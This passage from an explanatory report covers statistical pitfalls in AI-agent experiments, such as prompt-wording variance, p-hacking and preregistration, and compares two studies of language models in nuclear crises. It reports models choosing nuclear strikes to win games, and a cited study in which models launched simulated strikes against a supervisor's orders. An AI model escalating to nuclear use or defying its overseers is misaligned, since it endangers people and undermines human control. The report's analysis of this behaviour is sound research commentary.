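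Free-text replies avoid the lean towards yes or no, but a person or another model must then score them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge the safety of 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for about 44% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

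Models also differ in how sensitive they are to format. The change from paragraph to list shifted GPT-5.2's results by 76 points, Claude Haiku 4.5's by about 77, Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 36 and DeepSeek V3.2's by about 1. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format was irrelevant. Even a model that keeps its name may change, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that an unannounced update halfway through a before-and-after study can be mistaken for a treatment effect.

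How much each source of variation matters depends on what the researcher measures. For the originality of answers, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance to the prompt, 41% to the choice of model and 11% to variation between runs. For the quantity of output, the figures are 4%, 51% and 34%. A researcher therefore can't take the right number of prompt wordings or runs from a study that measured something else.

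### How many wordings and how many runs

Suppose a researcher tests k wordings with n runs each and averages the results. The standard error of that average is

√(wording variance / k + run variance / (k × n)).

The wording variance measures how much the true rate differs between wordings, and the run variance measures how much runs of the same wording differ. Adding runs per wording reduces only the second term, while adding wordings reduces both.

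For example, an insurer might want to know how often its agent refers a claim to a human. If each run counts as 1 for a referral and 0 otherwise, and the referral rate is near 50%, the run variance is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Different wordings of the same instructions produce rates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the wording variance is 0.1² = 0.01.

| Wordings (k) | Runs of each (n) | Total runs | Standard error, in points |
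|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 |

With one wording and 1,000 runs, the standard error is √(0.01 + 0.00025), or about 10 points. With ten wordings and 100 runs of each, it is √(0.001 + 0.00025), or about 3.5 points. A researcher who ignored the variation between wordings would calculate a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 points, in both cases. With the single wording, that researcher would report a margin of about ±3 points, when the correct margin is about ±20.

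The researcher doesn't need to know the two variances beforehand. The simplest method is to calculate one referral rate per wording and treat each rate as a single observation, as one would with groups of agents. If the ten rates have a standard deviation of 11.2 points, the standard error is 11.2/√10, or about 3.5 points. The 11.2 is slightly larger than the true 10 because each rate also contains some noise from its 100 runs. Because there are only ten observations, the 95% interval extends about 2.26 standard errors, or 8 points, either side of the mean.

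To measure a treatment effect, a researcher should use every wording in both conditions. A phrase that makes referrals equally more common in both then cancels out, and wording adds error only if the effect itself varies from one wording to another. In the invented phone-contract experiment, the label's effect of 30 points had a standard error of 6.7. If that effect varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correct standard error with a single wording is about 12. Spreading the same 200 runs over ten wordings would reduce it to about 7.4.

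The formula assumes that the wordings resemble a random sample of those the researcher cares about. Ten light paraphrases by one person may all share that person's writing habits, which would make the calculated error too small. For a hospital's telephone agent, real callers' messages would be a better source of wordings. Messing also requires that the variants keep the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. Results from a yes-or-no version and a free-text version are better reported separately than averaged. Results from different models are usually better reported separately too, because an average doesn't describe any model that would be deployed.

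Messing's formula extends this one with terms for the questions, the models that judge the answers, and the interactions between these. In applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were roughly two to three times as large. The formula also shows when extra spending does little to reduce the error. For the safety ratings, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%. A small pilot that varies each factor a little can show which term is large before the researcher pays for the full study.

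### Why cheap experiments invite searching

Researchers who can easily vary an experiment can also choose among the results. Four models, three temperatures, ten wordings and three scoring rules make 360 versions of one experiment. At a dollar and thirty seconds each, running them all would cost $360 and take three hours. Adding two ways of handling refusals would double the number of versions to 720.

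At the usual 5% significance level, a test of an effect that does not exist has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. With ten independent tests of such effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 360 tests of effects that do not exist, the expected number of false positives is 18. Versions of one experiment are not fully independent, because they share models and scenarios, so the 40% is only a guide.

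Ignoring the variation between wordings makes false positives more common. Suppose a label has no effect on average, but its effect in individual wordings varies by a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 runs per condition and choice rates near 50%, an ordinary test on one wording will be significant about 26% of the time. A researcher who tries ten wordings has about a 95% chance of finding at least one significant effect. That effect may be real for that wording and will probably reappear when somebody reruns the same prompt, but it would be false to claim that the label has an effect on average.

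Even an honest researcher may rewrite a prompt because the agent seems to have misunderstood it, and stop rewriting once the results look sensible. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studied models that label text for researchers, a different task that involves the same choices. It found that a deliberate search could turn up at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a significant effect for 94.4% of hypotheses with no true difference.

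*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes an example of p-hacking in research on people. Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell published findings about plate sizes and overeating that influenced public policy. Investigators found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared, and journals retracted 18 papers.

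### Simulating the same people in 252 ways

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins measured how much such choices matter when agents stand in for people. The study started with 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. Cummins then simulated the same people in 252 ways, varying which of nine models was used, the temperature or reasoning setting, the amount of personal information provided, and whether the questions were asked together or separately.

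The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 in the human data and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. With 85 simulated people, chance would usually move such an estimate by about 0.2 either way, so chance alone cannot explain the whole range. The most accurate version used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 and gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5. Fixing the temperature at 0 would not have removed this variation, because the versions at that setting covered the full range.

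The human benchmark was itself uncertain. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the human benchmark by 0.26, so the typical simulation was about as accurate as a very small human survey. But a researcher with only one simulation could not tell whether it was typical.

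Argyle and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 reproduced the relationships among Americans' political views, habits and backgrounds. In a second test, Cummins repeated that task on 500 of the survey's respondents in 66 versions, 53 of which gave usable data. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original simulation.

Researchers cannot rely on copying the settings of a successful study. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full personal information did best in the second test but was only at the 27th percentile in the first. Both tests concern survey answers, and Cummins cautions against assuming the results apply to simulations in which agents act.

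### Vaccaro's case for preregistration

Vaccaro, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that experiments with AI agents give researchers many design choices and are also cheap to rerun, a combination that is seldom available. Experiments on people offer many choices too, but recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try them all. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring leave less to choose.

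Vaccaro lists the choices researchers make at every stage, from picking the agent to writing the report. Some have no equivalent in research with human participants. A researcher can let the agent reason at greater length in one condition, clear or keep its memory between trials, change which documents it retrieves, or ask again after it refuses. Published papers often don't mention such choices. A paper may present results from GPT-4 without mentioning that the researchers also tried Claude and Gemini.

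Vaccaro's anchoring demonstration has 2,430 versions, which combine nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. From these results, a researcher could pick three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check. Each result would be genuine, but a reader could miss that the effect looks general only because of how the researcher chose the models. Vaccaro describes the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models are really prone to anchoring.

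Vaccaro proposes preregistration because psychology adopted it after a similar problem. In a large replication project in 2015, only 36% of the replications found significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies, and the replicated effects were about half as large. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. That would be expected if preregistration limits searching for significant results, although researchers who choose to preregister may also differ from those who don't.

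Vaccaro's template for experiments with agents asks for much more detail than a standard registration.

| What the researcher records beforehand | What this makes harder |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date of access, temperature, seeds, and limits on length, time and retries | Switching models, or giving one condition more room to reason, after seeing results |
| Every prompt word for word, including examples and the rules for retrieving documents | Rewording until an effect appears |
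| How many prompts and models the pilot tests covered, and whether their results shaped the hypotheses | Presenting the survivor of a search as a first attempt |
| The main outcome, the statistical test, the rule for interpreting it, and any model used for scoring | Choosing the outcome that worked |
| Rules for refusals, malformed replies and other exclusions | Dropping inconvenient answers |
| Every variant in a planned robustness check, with a promise to report them all | Reporting only the variants that agree |

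The researcher also states whether and where the raw outputs and code will be available, and confirms that data collection has not begun. The plan may have stages if the researcher fixes the rules for moving between them in advance. For instance, the researcher may plan to switch to harder questions if agents answer more than 90% of the pilot questions correctly. Departures from the plan are acceptable if the researcher discloses and justifies them in the paper.

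Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require registration, or at least to make authors explain why they did not register. Funders could make registration a condition of grants, as they already do for clinical trials.

### Objections to the proposal

Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, because anyone who distrusts the result can run another version. Vaccaro replies that the low cost also makes it easy to search for a desired result, and that registration makes this somewhat harder. She notes that researchers can also redo reviews of existing medical studies at almost no cost, and that they now routinely register these reviews because the conclusions depend so much on which studies they include. Horton's argument works better for a famous result that many people will retest than for a report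 that a hospital must act on next month.

Publishing the code lets anybody rerun the experiment, but rerunning it only confirms that one version gives the reported numbers. Readers still don't know what the other 359 versions would give, and reviewers with a deadline rarely have time to try them.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration also suits researchers who would rather estimate quantities or make predictions than test hypotheses, though they may see it as a tool for significance tests. Their plan can equally specify an estimate and its interval, or the data on which they will score a prediction.

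The complaint that any single registered version is arbitrary is harder to answer. If a researcher registers one wording and tests it honestly, the standard error from wording is still 10 points. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of versions and a rule for combining them, which also supplies the several wordings the formula requires. Registration alone cannot correct a weak design. Vaid's preregistered comparison of networks with and without warnings had only four networks per condition.

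Strict plans might discourage exploration, which is also valuable. Vaccaro would let researchers explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory and confirm the important ones in a new study. Bose's trouble with curly apostrophes shows why plans need this flexibility, since a researcher who strictly followed a registered scoring rule would have kept missing the refusals. Vaccaro's proposal would let the researcher correct the rule, disclose the change and report both sets of results.

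### Running the study first and registering it afterwards

The most serious weakness of preregistration here is that a researcher can finish the experiment in an afternoon, register it that evening and rerun it the next day, so that the result looks like a successful prediction. Human experiments leave payment and recruitment records that make this harder to hide, but anyone can open an account with an AI company and run an agent privately. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose pilot tests and state that data collection has not begun. These requirements don't prevent the practice, but they force a researcher who does it to lie explicitly, which is riskier.

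Thomas and colleagues propose a method that makes it impossible to run the confirmatory test early. The researcher registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the study on the first qualifying model released. They tested this with two questions whose true answers they knew. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (they took the true figure to be zero), and the other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories (about 50%). They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a false result whenever the model's answers exceeded the truth by at least 3 points.

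The false result did not reappear on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and in 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure, registering the study on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven false results on the previous model did not reappear on Grok 4.20. Real effects that the researchers added to the diary data reappeared about as often on the next model as in a repeat measurement of the same model.

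The 73% for the diaries reflects the lenient threshold more than the procedure. With only 100 diary pairs, an unbiased model would reach 53% or more by chance about 31% of the time, so a fresh test would block about 69% of false results even if the prompts had no influence. A conventional 5% test, which requires 59% here, should let fewer false results through. The tests also involved labelling text, and nobody yet knows how well the procedure works when agents play games or make decisions.

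Waiting for a better model offers little protection if the researcher remains free to search for a prompt that gives the desired result. Thomas and colleagues found at least one prompt that produced a false result on four of the six models released after their registration. The wait for a new model is also short, with a median of about ten days for someone registering on a random date during the study period.

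The method suits claims about AI models in general, but it suits a hospital less well, because the hospital needs to know about the model it has bought, not the next one. The hospital could instead have someone outside the testing team write new scenarios and keep them sealed until the team has registered its prompts and scoring rules. The team could still search for a favourable prompt, but not by trying prompts on those scenarios.

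### Checks that work alongside registration

For human proxies, Cummins similarly recommends using one part of the human data to choose the settings and the other to test them. In the study of 85 people, the settings that did best on the first half missed the human correlation by 0.003 there but by 0.381 in the second half. In the study of 500, the match fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. Splitting the data showed that the settings chosen in the smaller study had matched the first half by luck, but finding good settings probably requires a larger sample.

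A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable versions of a study and shows the range of results. Thomas and colleagues object that researchers can also choose which versions to include, so they should register the set in advance. Every version should also test the same claim. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes in the situation from changes in how the prompt presents it. For example, if polarisation among simulated social media users depends on who is connected to whom, the claim applies only to some real networks, because they differ in this way too. If cooperation depends on whether a persona is written as a list or a paragraph, the result depends on the implementation. Ye and colleagues would require the widest checks for claims that guide policy and accept lighter ones for a study that only generates hypotheses.

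Complete transcripts let outsiders rescore the answers, count the refusals and see whether agents recognised the experiment. They do not reveal abandoned prompts, so *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) asks researchers to report the number and history of unsuccessful prompts. Researchers have not fully accepted such demands. More than two-thirds of a panel of 80 experts supported each of 14 items in the checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues, including the exact model version, the exact prompts and shared code. Transcripts, comparisons with other models, and the risk that a model saw the materials in training did not reach that threshold and are optional.

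Independent replication is the best protection against an undisclosed search, provided that the second team writes its own wordings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that other teams run the same specification on different model families and later versions. This also helps when a model changes or disappears, because a later team can still test whether the conclusion holds for other models. If it doesn't, the original finding may still have been correct about the old model, but the archived transcripts are the main evidence left.

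AI can reduce the work involved in some of this checking. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and main claim from 180 published studies and had it write its own analysis. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. Of these, it reached the original conclusion in 80% but came very close to the original effect size in only 24%. A journal could use such a system to flag papers for human review. But reanalysing the same data cannot show whether an effect would hold if the experiment were worded differently. Testing that requires new runs of the experiment.

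### A checklist for reading a study

- **Whose behaviour does the claim concern?** A claim about people needs human data, and a claim about a product needs tests of that product with its real instructions and tools.
- **How many wordings and scenarios did the researchers use?** If there was only one, the margin of error describes that prompt alone, however many runs there were.
- **Does the margin of error count the right thing?** It should treat each wording or group of agents as one observation.
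- **What happened when the answer format changed?** Look for how the researchers scored free text and what they did with refusals.
- **Which models, versions and settings did they test, and when?** "AI agents" in a title may mean one model that has since been replaced.
- **How many versions did they try before this one?** If the paper doesn't say, treat a barely significant result as a suggestion.
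- **Did they register the plan before they could have known the result?** Compare the plan with the paper, because registration helps little if nobody checks for changes.
- **Can outsiders read the prompts and transcripts?** Without them, nobody can tell a change of judgement from a scoring error or a recognised test.
- **Has another team found the same effect with its own wordings and a current model?** A rerun of the original prompt is much weaker support.

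## What the nuclear crisis experiments show

Two studies tested whether language models would use nuclear weapons or recommend them in a crisis, and their best-known figures seem to contradict each other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models led rival states through simulated crises, and tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models gave advice on nuclear crises, and fewer than 2% of any model's answers recommended using a nuclear weapon. The difference in design explains much of the gap.

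### The first experiments, in 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put agents in charge of invented countries and had another model work out the consequences of their actions. The agents could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary by Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common overall. In a policy brief on Rivera's study, Stanford HAI cites an earlier finding, from 2021, that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

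Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China with 107 national security experts and had models simulate the same teams. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices.

### How Payne's game works

Payne's two fictional states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other has 347 but a much larger army. Each pairing of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which may differ from the announcement. Both sides choose at the same time.

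The actions form a ladder of 30 steps. Each step has a numerical value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration scores 125, and a tactical strike on a military target scores 450. The models are given only verbal descriptions of the steps, not the values.

The side that goes higher on the ladder gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. Otherwise a game ends when one side surrenders, when both launch an all-out attack or when the turns run out. No game can end in a negotiated settlement, so a concession gives up ground without bringing peace. This makes it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, one of Payne's most alarming results. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions,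 which made up about 7% of choices.

Payne also added accidents to the games. Each nuclear move had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating one to three steps further than intended, and only the side that made the move knew this was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake, although the models were prompted to consider doing so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. An AI tool that helped officers interpret an enemy's behaviour could also mistake an accident for a deliberate escalation.

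### What the 95% counts

The figure means that in 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or more. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted all 40 turns without either side going above 125.

Payne labels every step from 450 upwards "tactical use", but two of those steps are threats. At 850, a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. The scoring rules discount these threats until a state has used a nuclear weapon, and Payne notes that the discount applied three times. If those were three separate games in which no state went on to use a weapon, nuclear weapons were actually used in 17 of 21 games, or 81%. Some levels are also higher than the model chose, because an accident raised them. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after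 choosing 950 in one game and 725 in the other.

Some of the confusion in the coverage comes from a second 95% figure, the share of games in which both sides at least signalled a readiness to use nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses this meaning in its headline and refers to threats in its first sentence, but then quotes Payne as saying that there was tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the count as 20 of 21 matches. Both articles use Payne's label, so the ambiguity began in the paper.

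Payne (2026) wrote in the blog post *Shall we play a game?* that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, and Axios repeated this. But in the paper, the 25% covers all nuclear moves, including mere announcements. For moves at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another, based on 28 moves.

A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, parodies the coverage. Its headline is accurate about the tournament, where two all-out wars were accidental and one was deliberate. It would be worthless as a forecast, because Payne chose how often accidents happen.

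### An interval for 20 games out of 21

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 86% to 104% here, which is impossible. It works badly with few observations and a rate near 100%. The Wilson interval avoids the problem:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For a rate of 20 in 21 games, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 77% to 99%. If the games were independent, that would be the plausible range for the rate in further games of the same kind.

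The results don't show how models would behave in games of a different kind. All 21 games used the same escalation ladder, the same scoring and one of seven scenarios, and those scenarios push hard towards escalation. One includes the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Another mentions the nuclear taboo but adds that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. As with repeated runs of one prompt, more games would only make the estimated rate more precise for these seven scenarios and these rules.

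Other designs have produced very different results. An article in War on the Rocks describes a later test in which the models found ways out of the crisis, even after the experimenters gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models began using nuclear weapons when the experimenters told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) describes a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. Its instructions included a penalty for escalation, and it never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more measured than the real Kremlin. This was a single game with an old model, so it is weak evidence of how often such a system would escalate, but it suggests that instructions can also push a model towards restraint.

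### How deadlines reversed the results

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond the general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

| | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
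| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

The wins and losses exclude games that models played against themselves. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 changed far more than the other models. It reached 450 in only one of its five games without a deadline, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The change in its win rate is weaker evidence of a deadline effect, since chance would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time.

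The deadline may not be the cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Threats of a first strike and of the regime's destruction appear only in those games. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but considers the deadline the likelier explanation. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

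The rules also make a late nuclear strike a good move. Nuclear combat destroys a state's own forces, but that loss hardly matters when there are no more turns to play, whereas a real government would have to deal with the aftermath. In one game, whoever held more territory after turn 15, the last turn, gained control of all the mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that there was no future turn in which to recover, ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

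Still, the rules were the same for all three models, and only GPT-5.2 changed its average action much when deadlines were added. Real crises also come with ultimatums. A defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have wrongly concluded that it was reliably restrained, an error that a second set of scenarios can expose.

### Asking for advice 380,000 times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, had the model act as an adviser and answer one multiple-choice question. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In one, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, and the model must recommend one of five options: do not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

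The researchers expanded the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by placing different real countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, giving 380,560 responses. Because many of these responses share a scenario, the unit of analysis is the scenario, and each scenario has equal weight.

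On escalation questions, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE 4.5, from Baidu) to 23% (GLM-4.7, from Zhipu AI). Nearly all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9% of answers. But Gemini also chose no escalation more often than any other model, so ranking the models by one of these figures alone would give a poor idea of its behaviour.

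In a crisis, Claude chose nuclear options less often than most models. But when asked whether a state should join an arms control agreement, it advised against cooperation in 54% of answers, more often than five of the other seven models. When asked whether a state should build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 98.9% of the time.

### Answers that change when nothing important does

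The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. Even a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵), so the 43% figure does not mean the answers were close to random. The order of the options also changed between runs, which may explain some of the disagreement, although no position attracted much more than an equal share of the escalation answers.

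The size of the changes is more worrying. For 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. An officer who asked once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

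Changing the country had a larger effect than adding pressure. On average, the eight models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling this bias, because the countries' real policies differ. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Answers also varied between models for the same country. When advising North Korea, GLM chose nuclear options in 55% of answers and Claude in 14%. An analyst using a model to anticipate North Korean decisions could therefore judge the threat differently depending on which model they used.

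The added sentences said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the strike was strategic, the share of nuclear answers rose from 16% to 24% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 17% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 25% for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the strike was tactical, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly. Jensen and colleagues always added the two sentences together, so it is unclear which one had the effect.

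The researchers also tested whether the fixed list of options constrained the models' answers. They took one prompt from each of 17 scenarios, added "None of the above" and asked any model that chose it for an alternative. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control, where every alternative was conditional cooperation. Two of the researchers then compared all 40 alternatives, from every kind of question, with the models' original answers. For 28, at least one of them judged that the alternative matched the model's usual choice. Of the other 12, eight favoured restraint or cooperation and four favoured force. The list therefore distorts the arms control results more than the escalation results, although 64 answers to eight escalation prompts are a small sample.

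### Why the two figures don't contradict each other

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's role | Leader of an invented state | Adviser to a real state |
| What it does | Makes a series of moves against an opponent | Answers one question |
| What the headline figure counts | Games in which either side reached 450 at least once | Single answers that recommend a nuclear threat or nuclear use |
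| Headline figure | 95% | 8% to 23%, depending on the model |

The chance of reaching 450 at least once in a game can be much higher than the chance on any single choice. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two choices per turn, or about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 9% chance of reaching 450, about 95% of games would get there at least once (1 − 0.91³¹). With a 2% chance per choice, about 47% would.

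The "95% of games" figure is compatible with models that stay below the nuclear threshold on most turns. Payne's paper lists 28 moves at 450 or above that had a following turn, about 4% of some 658 choices. Even if both sides had also crossed that threshold on the last turn of every game, the share would be only about 11%. The choices weren't independent, because one side's escalation changes what the other faces, so this rough arithmetic cannot convert one study's figure into the other's.

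GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached 450 in all eight of its games with deadlines, but it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. Neither number is the model's true rate of nuclear use, because the games were a competition for territory in which the model had often been losing for several turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked single questions that offered milder options alongside the nuclear ones.

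### Evidence about models or about people

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating games between models as wargames. They describe a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, whereas a game played only by models provides data about models. Human players bring professional habits, loyalties and fears to the game, and the discussion afterwards brings out why they acted as they did.

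They also offer an explanation for the escalation. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn the exaggeration. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the models in Jensen and colleagues' study presumably learned from much the same literature and recommended no escalation in 32% to 58% of their answers. Models may learn to escalate from their training, while the scenario and the scoring determine how often they do it.

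Payne partly agrees. He presents the results as a study of "machine psychology" and says that simulations can inform strategy only after researchers have compared them with human reasoning. But Payne also uses the tournament to test theories about states. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against the other models despite having the stronger nuclear arsenal, and Payne counts this as evidence against the view that material power decides conflicts. Payne also suggests that the taboo on nuclear use may be weaker among people than it seems, since there are only 80 years of evidence. Panda and Reddie have the better argument here. The tournament had no human players, so it cannot show that people would behave similarly. People given the same rules might also have reached 450 in 20 of 21 games, in which case the 95% rate would mostly reflect the game rather than the models.

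Panda and Reddie wrongly credit Payne's paper with the hypothesis that training on human feedback makes models prone to escalate. Payne suggests nearly the opposite, that this training restrained GPT-5.2 until a deadline overcame the restraint, and adds that outsiders cannot confirm this. Both sides agree that the results matter for anyone who plans to use these models. Panda and Reddie would have the models write scenarios, question the players' assumptions and analyse transcripts, while people make the decisions.

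### Human control and military advice

According to an Arms Control Association fact sheet that Jensen and colleagues cite, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have made some kind of public commitment that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These commitments cover only the final decision. A model could still write the intelligence summary, list the options or estimate how the enemy will respond, and the human making the decision would be relying on its work.

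This kind of use is a more immediate prospect than giving a machine launch authority. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, but he said models already advise human strategists. Axios reports that the US military used Claude during the raid on Nicolás Maduro in January. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory but write in their own names, describe a Pentagon strategy that relies on AI to interpret battlefield information and also includes plans to integrate nuclear command and communications.

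They doubt that one country could check whether another was keeping such a promise. Under an earlier treaty, inspectors could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will recommend, or how much weight a general gives to its recommendation.

Payne's results give a ministry good reason to test an advice tool with and without deadlines, and to include accidents that the tool might mistake for aggression. The results from Jensen and colleagues are a reason to ask each question several times, show officers all the answers, and repeat the test with different countries. Testers should also let the tool propose an action that isn't on the list.

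Neither study tested a deployed system with its own documents and instructions, or measured whether officers follow the advice. The results therefore don't show that an advice tool would start a nuclear war in 95% of crises, or that a tool which recommends nuclear use in under 2% of answers is safe. Nuclear threats were far more common than nuclear use in the second study, and staff who kept seeing threats among the recommended options might come to regard them as routine. The harm a tool does may depend on whether experienced officers question its advice and reject its worst suggestions, as well as on how often it gives bad advice.

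The press has mostly used the 95% figure as a warning. Axios cited it to argue that systems already in military use may escalate rapidly under pressure, and told readers to prepare for AI that likes nuclear weapons. Neither Axios nor Panda and Reddie mention an official who has relied on the figure, though one may have. Fujimoto and Benz base their case for arms control on Rivera's experiments and a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. That disobedience matters more to the question of human control than the number of games in which models used nuclear weapons.

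## What the medical experiments show

The two nuclear studies differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap between their results. A dispute about medical triage is easier to explain, because a second team reran the first team's cases and changed the prompt one part at a time. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the case requires, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent.

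### The test of ChatGPT Health

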